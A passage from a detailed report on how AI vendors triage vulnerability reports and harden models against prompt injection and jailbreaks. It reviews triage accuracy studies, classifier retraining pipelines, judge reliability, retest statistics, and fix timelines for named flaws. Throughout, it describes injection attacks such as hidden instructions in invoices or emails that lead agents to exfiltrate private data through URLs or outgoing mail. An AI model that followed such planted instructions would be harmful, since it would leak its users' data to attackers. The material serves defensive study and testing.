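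Kakavas writes that the remaining 15% of reports go straight to people, but Elastic could identify those disagreements only because it already knew the human decisions. For a new report, Elastic has to rely on the adversarial review to detect that the analysis is wrong. The review also found errors in about 15% of cases, but Elastic has not shown that these were the same reports.

A study of very different reports shows how much the baseline matters. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports, of which 86% were valid. They asked GPT-5 to judge a test set drawn from these reports. It was right 82% of the time, but always answering "valid" would have been more accurate. GPT-5 caught only 28% of the invalid reports.

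Zheng and colleagues then tested GPT-5 on one category, information disclosure, giving it similar past reports with the reasons for any rejections. It caught 86% of the invalid reports, up from 29%. Adding only the company's scope rules lowered its overall accuracy. Kakavas also found that past acceptance rates improved Elastic's agent more than any other change. But even with the examples, about 41% of the reports that GPT-5 rejected were valid. A company that closed reports because GPT-5 rejected them would lose many real findings.

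Agreement with human decisions is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The researcher with the higher reputation got the better result in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. Experienced researchers may supply better evidence in videos or comments, which comparing the texts would miss. Still, an agent trained to match human decisions could learn to favour well-known researchers.

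### "Narratives Mislead"

Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested whether language models can assign the right severity from a full report. They took 240 reports from the bounty platform Huntr on which the researcher and vendor had agreed a CVSS rating, and asked eight models to score each one, using up to four prompt styles.

The best combinations chose the correct severity level for 49.58% of reports, while always answering "Medium" would have scored 39.17%. Further training on other reports raised the best result to 56.25%, but the researchers chose that training setup using the same 240 reports, so they call the figure an optimistic upper bound.

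The models' mistakes were mostly overratings. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of reports too high, and the worst overrated 91%. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low-severity reports. A company using these ratings would find minor flaws mixed in with serious ones near the top of its queue.

Feng and colleagues trace the overrating to differences between how researchers write and how CVSS works:

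- **Possible harm.** One report showed that an attacker could overwrite files and mentioned what this could lead to. The flaw disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidentiality as High.
- **Severe harm.** CVSS adds to the score when an attack crosses from one security authority into another. Models treated serious damage as evidence of such a crossing. They all made this mistake on an example from the CVSS specification itself.
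- **Missing information.** Models often noted that a report was incomplete, then assumed the worst.

These explanations fit the lack of Low ratings. A model can justify a high score with one plausible attack, but a low score requires ruling out anything worse, and few reports contain enough evidence for that. Researchers also usually earn more for severe flaws, so they have a reason to emphasize what could happen. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for overrating, because Feng and colleagues examined the models' reasoning in depth on only four reports.

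They also tested mostly older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In a small trial with newer ones, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a score of 6.1 to a flaw that let someone change an account's email address without a password. It reasoned that the attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed. After a model reorganized the report to separate observed effects from claimed consequences, Opus gave the flaw 4.2.

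It is hard to say which score was right, because Huntr had published 8.1 for this flaw and the US National Vulnerability Database 3.5. The two sources disagreed on three of the four reports in the trial, so some of the "errors" in the main study may be defensible ratings. But random disagreement between people would not by itself explain why the models so often scored too high. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, found the same tendency in four older models that rated 384 vulnerabilities using the SSVC framework.

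### Why the two results differ

Elastic's 85% is how often the agent and a person agreed on whether to accept a report, while Feng and colleagues measured whether a model chose the right severity level. Elastic has not published how often its agent's CVSS scores match those of its engineers. The next table compares each result with the simplest rule for the same task.

| Test | Decision | Correct or in agreement | Simplest rule |
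|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic's agent | Accept or reject | 85% | Always reject: about 70% to 74% (estimated) |
| GPT-5, tested by Zheng and colleagues | Valid or invalid | 82% | Always valid: 86% |
| Best prompting, tested by Feng and colleagues | Severity level | 49.58% | Always Medium: 39.17% |
| Best further training, tested by Feng and colleagues | Severity level | 56.25% | Always Medium: 39.17% |

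Elastic's agent also has advantages over the other models, including detailed product rules, past acceptance rates and a second review, but it has shown the same weakness. Kakavas reports that in over 30% of analyses, early versions adopted the researcher's framing without checking it. The second review also caught inflated CVSS scores, including some where the first analysis had assumed the attack required fewer privileges than it did.

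The evidence therefore supports using an agent to recommend whether to accept a report, but gives much less reason to let it set the severity alone. Feng and colleagues suggest having the model choose the individual CVSS ratings and ordinary software calculate the score, since some models got the arithmetic wrong. They also suggest having the model mark missing facts as unknown, and sending a report to a person when a high score depends on speculation. However, structured forms would show a researcher who wants a larger reward exactly which field to exaggerate.

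### Reports about prompt injection and jailbreaks

Both evaluations mainly concern ordinary software bugs, and neither gives separate results for prompt injections or jailbreaks. Some of their lessons should still apply. A jailbreak report can describe a vague answer about chemistry as a step towards a weapon, and a model that treats "could lead to" as proof will overrate its severity. An agent would also need to be given each company's own rules, such as Microsoft's rule that it never accepts a leaked system prompt.

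Attacks on the triage model are harder to prevent when reports describe AI vulnerabilities. A team that handles ordinary bugs can treat hidden instructions in a report as a sign of bad faith, but a valid report of a prompt injection has to include the text of the injection. A filter that blocked such text would block the reports the team most needs, so the agent has to read the attack without obeying it. This makes Elastic's decision to give the agent no power to act even more important.

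Reproduction is less conclusive for an unreliable injection. Elastic's reproduction attempts replace a judgement with a yes or a no, but an injection that works only some of the time needs many attempts. Checking one that works 5% of the time takes about 59 attempts, which would cost between $47 and $289 as separate runs at Elastic's price of $0.80 to $4.90 per reproduction. Repeating the attack within one run should be cheaper. Elastic can also install its own software on an isolated machine, whereas a company whose product relies on another firm's hosted model would have to let the test machine contact that service.

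Even a successful jailbreak can be hard to judge. The agent can detect that a server has crashed, but someone has to decide whether an answer would help an attacker. The judging model may also refuse to read the report. One small model in the Feng study refused 70 of the 240 ordinary security reports when given only a basic prompt, and reports about weapons could well trigger more refusals.

Past acceptance rates, which helped Elastic the most, are less reliable for jailbreaks because companies have fewer past cases, their scope rules are changing, and each new model may have different weaknesses. A low acceptance rate from last year could lead an agent to underrate a serious new technique.

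### Automatic closing

Kakavas is not comfortable letting an AI system close reports by itself, but bounty platforms already do this. HackerOne's agents close clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that need no security action. Lee says the agents process close to half of all reports and match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions, but does not give an error rate. If a researcher comments on a closed report, a person reviews it, which is a useful safeguard but depends on the researcher objecting.

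HackenProof, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, goes further by triaging 70% of submissions without human involvement, and it aims to reach 85% by the end of 2026 (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). It received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, so its AI would be handling about 4,270 of them. Even at a 1% error rate, the AI would make about 43 mistakes a month.

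A platform can also make errors that the company cannot see. Elastic's agent never receives the reports that HackerOne's AI holds back, so the agent's 85% agreement rate does not cover those decisions.

### Apple's cap and the macOS flaw

Some companies limit how many reports a researcher can send. In June 2026 Apple introduced a cap on open reports and a 30-day wait for researchers who reach it, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. Apple was receiving many poor reports from amateurs using AI, and valid reports were getting lost among them (MacRumors, *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop*, 2026).

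The cap also stopped skilled researchers. Bynario, a seven-person security startup, reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, and Apple's system initially blocked it from reporting five of them, according to Sims in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. One was CVE-2026-43760, a flaw in macOS Screen Sharing that let a remote user with limited access read protected files and run commands with full control of the computer. TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* calls it high-severity and reports that Apple contacted Bynario directly to resolve the problem.

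Apple fixed the flaw on July 27, two days before Bynario published its research. The cap had been in force for less than two months, so it can't have delayed the report by longer than that. Other researchers also reported the flaw before July 27, according to Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords*, so the cap may not have delayed the fix at all. Fitzl explains in *Inside the screensharingd Bugs* that the attack worked only with an older type of screen-sharing password, and that people easily confuse this flaw with a separate one that needed no password.

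A cap on the number of reports saves Apple time only if people who send many reports mostly send bad ones. Bynario's findings show why that assumption is becoming weaker. AI helps skilled researchers find more real flaws, and it also helps amateurs write more invalid reports. Apple could reduce the problem by automatically raising a researcher's limit when their earlier reports prove valid.

Relying on reporters' past results makes it harder for newcomers to report anything. The software project Node.js began requiring a minimum HackerOne reputation score after receiving more than 30 reports in a month. Since February 2026, new researchers without a score have had to contact its security team through a chat group, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). A similar rule could exclude many people who find jailbreaks, since an ordinary user can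 discover one in conversation without having reported a software bug before.

The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 to give its maintainers a rest. Stenberg (2026) called the month a success for the team but could not yet say whether it had helped attackers. In October the project released a new version earlier than planned to fix one serious flaw, and the release also fixed 21 other vulnerabilities.

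## Turning a labelled report into a better safeguard

An accepted report contains one attack that worked. A safeguard trained on that text alone may miss reworded versions of the attack, so engineers build a larger set of examples around the report, train on most of them and keep the rest for testing.

### From one invoice to a training set

Suppose a vendor has confirmed the invoice attack, which worked in 14 of 20 attempts. The vendor has already made the assistant ask for approval before sending mail, and now wants its classifier to recognize similar instructions wherever they appear.

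The analysts first save the full exchange: the system prompt, the employee's request, the invoice with its hidden text, the model's answer, and every tool call with its result. They also record the model version, the assistant's permissions and the old classifier's decision. A screenshot of the sent email would prove the harm but give engineers almost nothing to train on. If the exchange contains a real contract, the analysts replace it with an invented one, because models sometimes repeat their training data.

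Next they label the exchange. The labels from intake helped route the report, but a training label must also specify what the safeguard should have done. Here the violation is sending a private document on a stranger's instructions, and the technique is hidden text in an attachment. A classifier that checks incoming material needs the invoice labelled "block", while one that checks the assistant's actions needs that label on the outgoing email. Retraining the main model takes more work because someone has to supply the correct response, an ordinary summary of the invoice with no email sent.

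A language model then writes perhaps 1,000 variants. Some change the wording or language. Others move the instruction to a calendar invitation or ask for a staff list instead of a contract. The engineers try the variants on an unprotected copy of the assistant and discard any that no longer attempt the violation. They also set aside whole families of variants for testing, such as all the calendar invitations. A random split would put nearly identical sentences in both the training and test sets, so a classifier could pass by memorizing phrases.

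The training set also needs harmless examples that resemble the attack.

| Example | Label | What the classifier should learn |
|---|---|---|
| The reported invoice | Block | The original attack |
| A shared file with a hidden request for the staff list | Block | The attack doesn't depend on invoices or contracts |
| An invoice that openly asks the customer to pay by Friday | Allow | Business documents often contain instructions to people |
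| A security newsletter that quotes an injection | Allow | Describing an attack differs from carrying one out |
| A brochure with white text that only describes a picture | Allow | Hidden text is not always an attack |

The engineers train the classifier on a mix of these examples, older attacks and ordinary traffic, so that it retains what it learned before. They then test it on the calendar invitations, on harmless documents left out of training, and on the older attacks. If it catches the attacks in invoices but misses those in invitations, it has learned too narrow a pattern, and the engineers need more varied examples.

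Before release, the new classifier can run on live traffic without blocking anything, while staff read the cases where the old and new classifiers give different results. The vendor then releases it in stages and keeps the old version ready to restore. After release, the team retests the live product with the original invoice, the reserved variants, and new attacks from people who know what has changed. The invoice stays in the test set for every later version of the model.

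### The Rapid Response experiment

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of building a defence from a handful of observed jailbreaks. They used six jailbreak strategies against three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with a classifier that checked prompts first. They gave the defences one, five or 25 successful examples of each strategy. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests.

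The researchers compared five ways of using these examples:

| Method | What it does with the examples |
|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains the existing classifier further on attacks and harmless prompts |
| Regex | Has a model write text patterns that match the attacks |
| Embedding | Turns prompts into lists of numbers and trains a simple classifier on them |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the classifier the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt |
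| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder to the user's prompt that counteracts similar attacks |

Guard fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on unfamiliar variants, such as a coded request that switched to a different code. Regex also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold after one example, but its effect dropped much more on unfamiliar variants, as one would expect of a method that matches text.

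The generated imitations were essential to this result. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on the observed examples alone, repeated to fill the training set, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across the familiar and unfamiliar tests. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, that fell to about 1.3%. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the imitations lowered the attack success rate by about 40%.

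All five methods increased refusals of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Guard fine-tuning caused only a small increase, but its training set included WildChat prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may partly have learned to recognise WildChat prompts, so the increase could be larger on another company's traffic.

The experiment supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument that some jailbreak repairs need only a few examples. However, the researchers chose the unfamiliar variants in advance, and nobody who knew how the retrained classifier worked tried to attack it. Rapid response also requires someone to notice the first attacks, and it comes too late if a single answer can cause great damage. It works better against harms that take an attacker many exchanges to cause, because the vendor can intervene partway through.

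### Sangfor's production system

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in commercial use. The security company Sangfor, where some of the researchers work, has used it since April 2026 to update a small classifier that screens customers' traffic.

Sangfor's staff first confirm that the classifier has failed and collect at least 30 examples, compared with one in Peng's experiment. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. For a new harmful topic, every harmless example covers that topic too. For instance, a request for help with gambling has a counterpart that discourages gambling, so the classifier can't succeed by blocking the whole subject. Another model checks the labels using rules written for that threat.

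The system next runs the current classifier eight times on each example. It keeps every example with a wrong or uncertain result, and a smaller share of those the classifier already handled well. It trains a new classifier on these examples and those from all earlier rounds. To qualify for release, the new classifier must have an F1 score of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. F1 falls both when the classifier misses attacks and when it blocks harmless requests. After two failed rounds, people take over.

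Between April and June 2026, this process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that write the examples also handle poorly. A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. These times are measured from when staff confirm a failure, so they exclude any time the attack was working unnoticed.

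Ming and colleagues give detailed results for two of the threats:

| Threat | Harmful requests caught, before and after | Harmless requests blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6%, 98.9% | 17.8%, 1.5% |
| Jailbreaks using role-play | 97.4%, 97.7% | 66.9%, 1.7% |

The old classifier already caught nearly all the role-play jailbreaks, but it did so by blocking two thirds of harmless role-play too, so almost all the benefit of retraining went to legitimate users. A triage team should save complaints about blocked work as carefully as reports of attacks, since both show what the classifier gets wrong.

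*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for unusual prompts and updates itself on them, without needing a human report. It kept a median F1 score of 85% on familiar prompts after these updates, though it learned complex jailbreaks more slowly. When Ming's team tested it on two kinds of misinformation, it never updated because the requests looked ordinary. Sangfor mostly learns of such gaps from customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through.

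*DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier continuously against an attacking model that keeps developing new strategies. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine test sets. That figure doesn't measure how much harmless material it blocked.

### OpenAI's attack-and-retrain loop

OpenAI also generates its own attacks against the agent in its Atlas web browser. The agent can read pages, click and type on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 22, 2025) describes the process.

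OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent by rewarding it when an injection succeeded. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary. The record gives OpenAI an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's full reasoning. In one attack found this way, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

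Engineers then train the agent on the attacks it still fails to resist, and use the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards around it. After discovering a new class of attacks this way, OpenAI retrained the model and gave it to all Atlas users before publishing the post. OpenAI can also add techniques it sees real attackers using, and a researcher's confirmed report could be added at the same point. The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it doesn't show how much safer the agent became.

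OpenAI published measurements for a successor seven months later. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model alongside a varied group of defending models, so that each side had to keep improving. They then used the attacking model's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), dated July 15, reports that the attacking model found a successful injection in 84% of test scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%.

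On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary abilities and says it checked for unnecessary refusals.

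The sixfold improvement is strong evidence that this training works. The 0.05% figure is harder to apply to other attackers, because GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from the same model that later tested it. The invoice attack is also indirect. On several tests of indirect injection in browsing and developer tools, OpenAI reports that the model resists more than 97% of attacks. Even at a 1% failure rate, an assistant would leak ten contracts for every 1,000 poisoned invoices it reads.

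### Google's process for Workspace

Google relies more openly on outside reports to protect Workspace, its suite of email, document and other office software. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, April 2, 2026) lists four sources of new attacks: human testers, automated testing, the AI reward programme and public disclosures. Google's staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates, label its technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. All the attacks go into one catalogue.

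A tool called Simula then generates variants, which engineers divide into training and validation sets. Gavish reports that Google generates 75% more of this data with the new workflow. That figure doesn't show how many more attacks Google stops.

For an urgent problem, Google staff can change a central set of rules, for example to require the user's confirmation, remove certain links or block a known text pattern. These changes take effect faster than retraining. Engineers can then retrain classifiers, rewrite the instructions given to models that check for attacks, and train Gemini itself to ignore planted instructions. They measure improvements by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without the new defence. Gavish says attack success rates have fallen but gives no figures.

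Google DeepMind had published figures for the last of these methods a year earlier, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Its researchers created varied conversations containing invented private data and used automated attacks to find injections that worked. They then generated the response Gemini should have given, such as a summary of the email with no data sent, and trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples. They included attacks through the email tool in the training and reserved the calendar tool for testing.

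The next table shows the success rates of three automated attack methods against the untrained Gemini 2.0 and against Gemini 2.5. Each method improved its attacks against the model under test.

| Attack method | Email tool | Calendar tool |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, which searches through many rewordings | 99.8%, then 53.6% | 100%, then 94.6% |
| Actor Critic, which also writes natural language | 66.2%, then 40.8% | 96.8%, then 59.6% |
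| Beam Search, which adds random-looking text | 74.8%, then 4.2% | 98.6%, then 0% |

The average fall was about 47 percentage points, but TAP still beat the trained model almost every time through the calendar tool. The model looked more robust in an easier test, in which the researchers reused 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped there. Any vendor that retests only with variants of the original report could make the same mistake, because those variants are attacks on the old safeguard.

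These tests left out the other safeguards in Google's products. Adding a simple warning to the prompt cut TAP's success rate on the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had cut it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this case came from the warning.

### Wrong labels

Training and testing both depend on someone deciding which attacks succeeded. If harmless answers are labelled "harmful", the retrained safeguard will block more legitimate work. If a judge misses successful attacks during the retest, a broken safeguard will appear to work.

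People can disagree about a label because they set different thresholds for harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people rate answers from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or higher as harmful. A 3 meant some relevant information with significant caveats, so a team that set the threshold at 4 would have labelled those answers harmless. The researchers reviewed 90 labels from outside workers and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions. At that rate, a training set of 4,000 examples would have about 200 disputed labels.

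The right labelling rule also depends on what the label is for. The people in that study judged whether the model had tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. This rule is sensible for teaching a model to refuse, but it would be a poor way to rate severity, because instructions that don't work don't help an attacker.

Generated variants can end up with the wrong label too. Peng and colleagues asked a model for a new version of a jailbreak that sought bomb-making instructions. The model instead wrote a request for a household device that could warn neighbours of an emergency. Training a classifier to block that request would teach it to refuse people preparing for a disaster.

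Companies have too many model answers for people to read, so they use automated judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four of these judges with 6,642 human labels. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. People had labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded most plain refusals. The result therefore applies to difficult cases, which are the ones a triage team most needs help with.

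Overcounting can make a weak attack look strong. One method in the study tries up to 10,000 slightly altered prompts and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

Other judges undercount harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with human votes on 596 answers. It reports precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful, and recall, the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged. A purpose-built classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had similar or better precision, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

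Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are really harmful. With these figures, the purpose-built classifier would flag about 233, for a reported attack success rate of 23%. The worst chat model would flag no more than about 15, for a rate of 1.5%. If a team knows its judge's precision and recall on similar answers, it can estimate the true rate:

true success rate = reported rate × precision / recall

Small judges are particularly risky in a retest. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that every standard judge with 7 to 9 billion parameters undercounted successful jailbreaks. On one set of answers, their labels gave a success rate of 0.0%, although people and larger models labelled many of the answers as successes. Counting how often a judge uses each label takes almost no effort and would reveal one that never labels an answer as a success.

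In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, one person checked 618 answers, most of which were hard for the automated grader to judge. The person counted 494 successful attacks, while the grader counted 402. When the grader's five judgements of an answer were split, its final verdict agreed with the person's no more often than chance would predict. A team could have people review these split cases first.

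Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, counted a jailbreak only if four of five models from different companies agreed. In most test runs, this panel rejected between a quarter and five sixths of the successes that a single scorer had flagged. The judges varied widely in strictness, with GPT-6 Astra Pro labelling 66.5% of the answers harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. But judges can also make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong according to the human labels. Even a large panel therefore needs to be checked against a sample of human labels.

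The invoice attack avoids most of these problems, because software can check whether the assistant sent the contract to the outside address. Google DeepMind used this kind of test and counted an attack as successful only if Gemini called the tool with the private data. Vendors should use such checks wherever an attack has a visible effect, and save human reviewers for jailbreaks that produce only text.

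Hostile reporters could also submit misleading examples to corrupt the training data, so a person should approve outside material before the system learns from it, as Sangfor's staff do.

### How many retests are enough

Suppose the vendor sends the original invoice to the repaired assistant 30 times and no contract leaks. As in reproducing a report, if each attempt works with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

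p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Attempts without a success | Rates ruled out with 95% confidence | Possible successes if an attacker tries 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% | Up to about 950 |
| 100 | Above about 3% | Up to about 300 |
| 300 | Above about 1% | Up to about 100 |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% | Up to about 10 |

Thirty attempts are enough to show a real improvement in this case because the attack originally worked about 70% of the time. They would provide very little evidence of a fix for an attack that originally worked 2% of the time, since it would have a 55% chance of failing 30 times in a row even without a repair. The team therefore needs the original success rate from the report to choose the number of retests.

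A judge that misses successful attempts weakens the test further. If it recognizes only 65% of them, 300 attempts with no reported successes rule out only success rates above about 1.5%. If it recognizes only 6%, they rule out only rates above about 17%.

Sending the same invoice 300 times measures how well the repair works against that invoice. Testing 300 variants gives a better idea of how well it works against the whole class, provided the variants are really different. Trying ten variants 30 times each provides much less information about the class than trying 300 different ones.

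The formula also assumes that the attacker doesn't learn from failure. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested this with an automated attacker that tried to extract three secrets from a system prompt and revised its prompts after each round of ten attacks. After 250 attacks on each defence, several defences that relied on models to follow rules or recognize attacks had leaked fragments but not all the secrets. When the attacks continued, all of these defences leaked all three secrets, the first after 39 rounds and the last after 277. The full leaks came suddenly, so the low scores in the early rounds gave little warning.

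A fixed filter that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. This supports enforcing limits in ordinary software where possible. But Deep and colleagues also detected leaks by exact match, so an altered secret could have passed the filter uncounted. Most of these researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences.

A vendor also needs to retest a repair when the model changes, because an update may not preserve it. Franco tried the same 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models, using two attack methods. The attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time on Fable 5 and 8.19% on its successor, Fable 5.1, though a newer attacking model may explain part of the difference.

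### The cost to harmless requests

Small changes in the false positive rate affect many people when a product is popular. If a new classifier blocks an extra 0.1% of harmless requests, it blocks 100,000 more in every 100 million. Anthropic acknowledged an increase in false positives from the classifier it trained after the Fable 5 report but gave no figure.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early classifier system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. At that rate, 100 million conversations would bring 380,000 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later system refused 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on live traffic, or 50,000 in 100 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts conversations and the other requests, and both may include some correct refusals. Still, they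 suggest that further work can make a classifier much less disruptive. In separate tests, people who tried to break the later system found no universal jailbreak that produced answers to all eight test questions at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards.

A small test can easily miss a rise of 0.1 percentage points, which is only five conversations in a sample of 5,000. Running the old and new classifiers on the same live traffic is more informative, because staff can read the requests that only the new one would block.

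Real attacks are also rare compared with ordinary use. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million requests are attacks, and the new classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. It blocks 990 attacks and about 100,000 harmless requests, so only about one blocked request in 100 is an attack. That many wrongly blocked requests might be acceptable if the classifier is meant to stop help with weapons, but not if it is meant to stop rude jokes.

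The vendor in the invoice case can block fewer harmless requests by using the new classifier only when the assistant reads an outside document and can also send mail. If 2 million of the 100 million requests meet both conditions, a false positive rate of 0.1% would block about 2,000 harmless requests instead of 100,000.

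## How long fixes for prompt injection and data leakage take

In ten published cases from 2025 and 2026, vendors took between one business day and about eight months to fix a prompt injection or data leak. One of the quickest fixes removed a single faulty setting, while a flaw that Microsoft rated Critical took the longest.

Security firms found nine of the ten flaws, and US government testers found the other. Most of the dates come from the finders' own accounts. For the rest, Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* reprints the security firm Noma's timeline, Red Hot Cyber gives the dates for Reprompt, and AgentShield's *What bothered me about the new SafeBreach Gemini paper wasn't the exploit* gives those for the security firm SafeBreach's attack on Google's Gemini.

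| Case | Reported | Acknowledged | Fixed | Published | Time to fix | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | About July 2025 | Not stated | Within one business day | Sept 12, 2025 | One business day | Not described |
| AgentForger (OpenAI) | June 4, 2026 | Within a day | Within four days | July 23, 2026 | 4 days | Removed a setting that links could control |
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce) | July 28, 2025 | July 31, 2025 | Sept 8, 2025 | Sept 25, 2025 | 42 days | Blocked output to untrusted addresses |
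| ShadowLeak (OpenAI) | June 18, 2025 | Sept 3, 2025 | Early August 2025 | Sept 18, 2025 | About 7 weeks | Stopped the agent altering web addresses |
| CamoLeak (GitHub) | Found in June 2025 | Not stated | By Aug 14, 2025 | Oct 8, 2025 | Up to 11 weeks | Switched off images |
| ZombieAgent (OpenAI) | Sept 26, 2025 | Reproduced Sept 30, 2025 | Dec 16, 2025 | Jan 8, 2026 | 81 days | Restricted links from emails |
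| SafeBreach's Gemini attack (Google) | Aug 17, 2025 | Not stated | November 2025 | By June 4, 2026 | 11 to 15 weeks | Not described |
| Reprompt (Microsoft) | Aug 31, 2025 | Not stated | Jan 13, 2026 | January 2026 | 135 days | Not described |
| GeminiJack (Google) | May or June 2025 | August 2025 | By November 2025 | Dec 8, 2025 | About 5 to 6 months | Separated two products |
| CoSnitch (Microsoft) | December 2025 | Not stated | Aug 18, 2026 | Aug 18, 2026 | About 8 months | Not described |

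### ChatGPT Agent: one business day

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes the fastest repair. ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks on websites and remote computers for its user. Testers from CAISI, the US government centre that later examined Fable 5, found two new software flaws in it. They first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker.

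The testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the model, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. CAISI reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

OpenAI doesn't explain the speed, but the circumstances suggest several reasons. CAISI had early access to the product and already understood how its parts fitted together. Its team included specialists in both cybersecurity and AI agents, so the report could cover the whole attack. The testers were also working directly with OpenAI, so nobody had to decide whether the report was in scope or search for the right contact.

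It probably also helped that the attack needed conventional software flaws as well as a hijacked model. Engineers could stop it by repairing the software, without first making the model resist every possible injection.

Few outside researchers have this kind of access, but the AgentForger flaw was fixed quickly without it. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes how a link could make ChatGPT build an agent inside a victim's company, connect it to the victim's email and files, and turn off its approval prompts. Zenity reported the flaw through the bounty platform Bugcrowd, like any other researcher. The flaw came from one setting in the link that accepted instructions from anyone, and OpenAI removed the setting within four days.

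OpenAI's work with the UK's AI Security Institute took much longer because it had a broader goal. From May to August 2025, the institute looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute tested prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tested them again. The two met about once a week. OpenAI triaged more than a dozen detailed reports. It responded to some by changing the product or how it enforced its policies, and to others by training classifiers further.

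The institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and use versions of its main models with some safeguards removed. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off many warnings that would probably have got an ordinary user banned. OpenAI doesn't give a repair time for each report, so we can't tell from this work how quickly it fixes a single jailbreak.

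### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends several minutes gathering information for a report. Users can connect it to their email. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, an attacker could send a user an email with hidden instructions and wait for the user to request research on their inbox. The agent would then find personal details in another message, add them to a web address and open that address, which sent the details to the attacker. The final version of the attack worked every time in Radware's tests.

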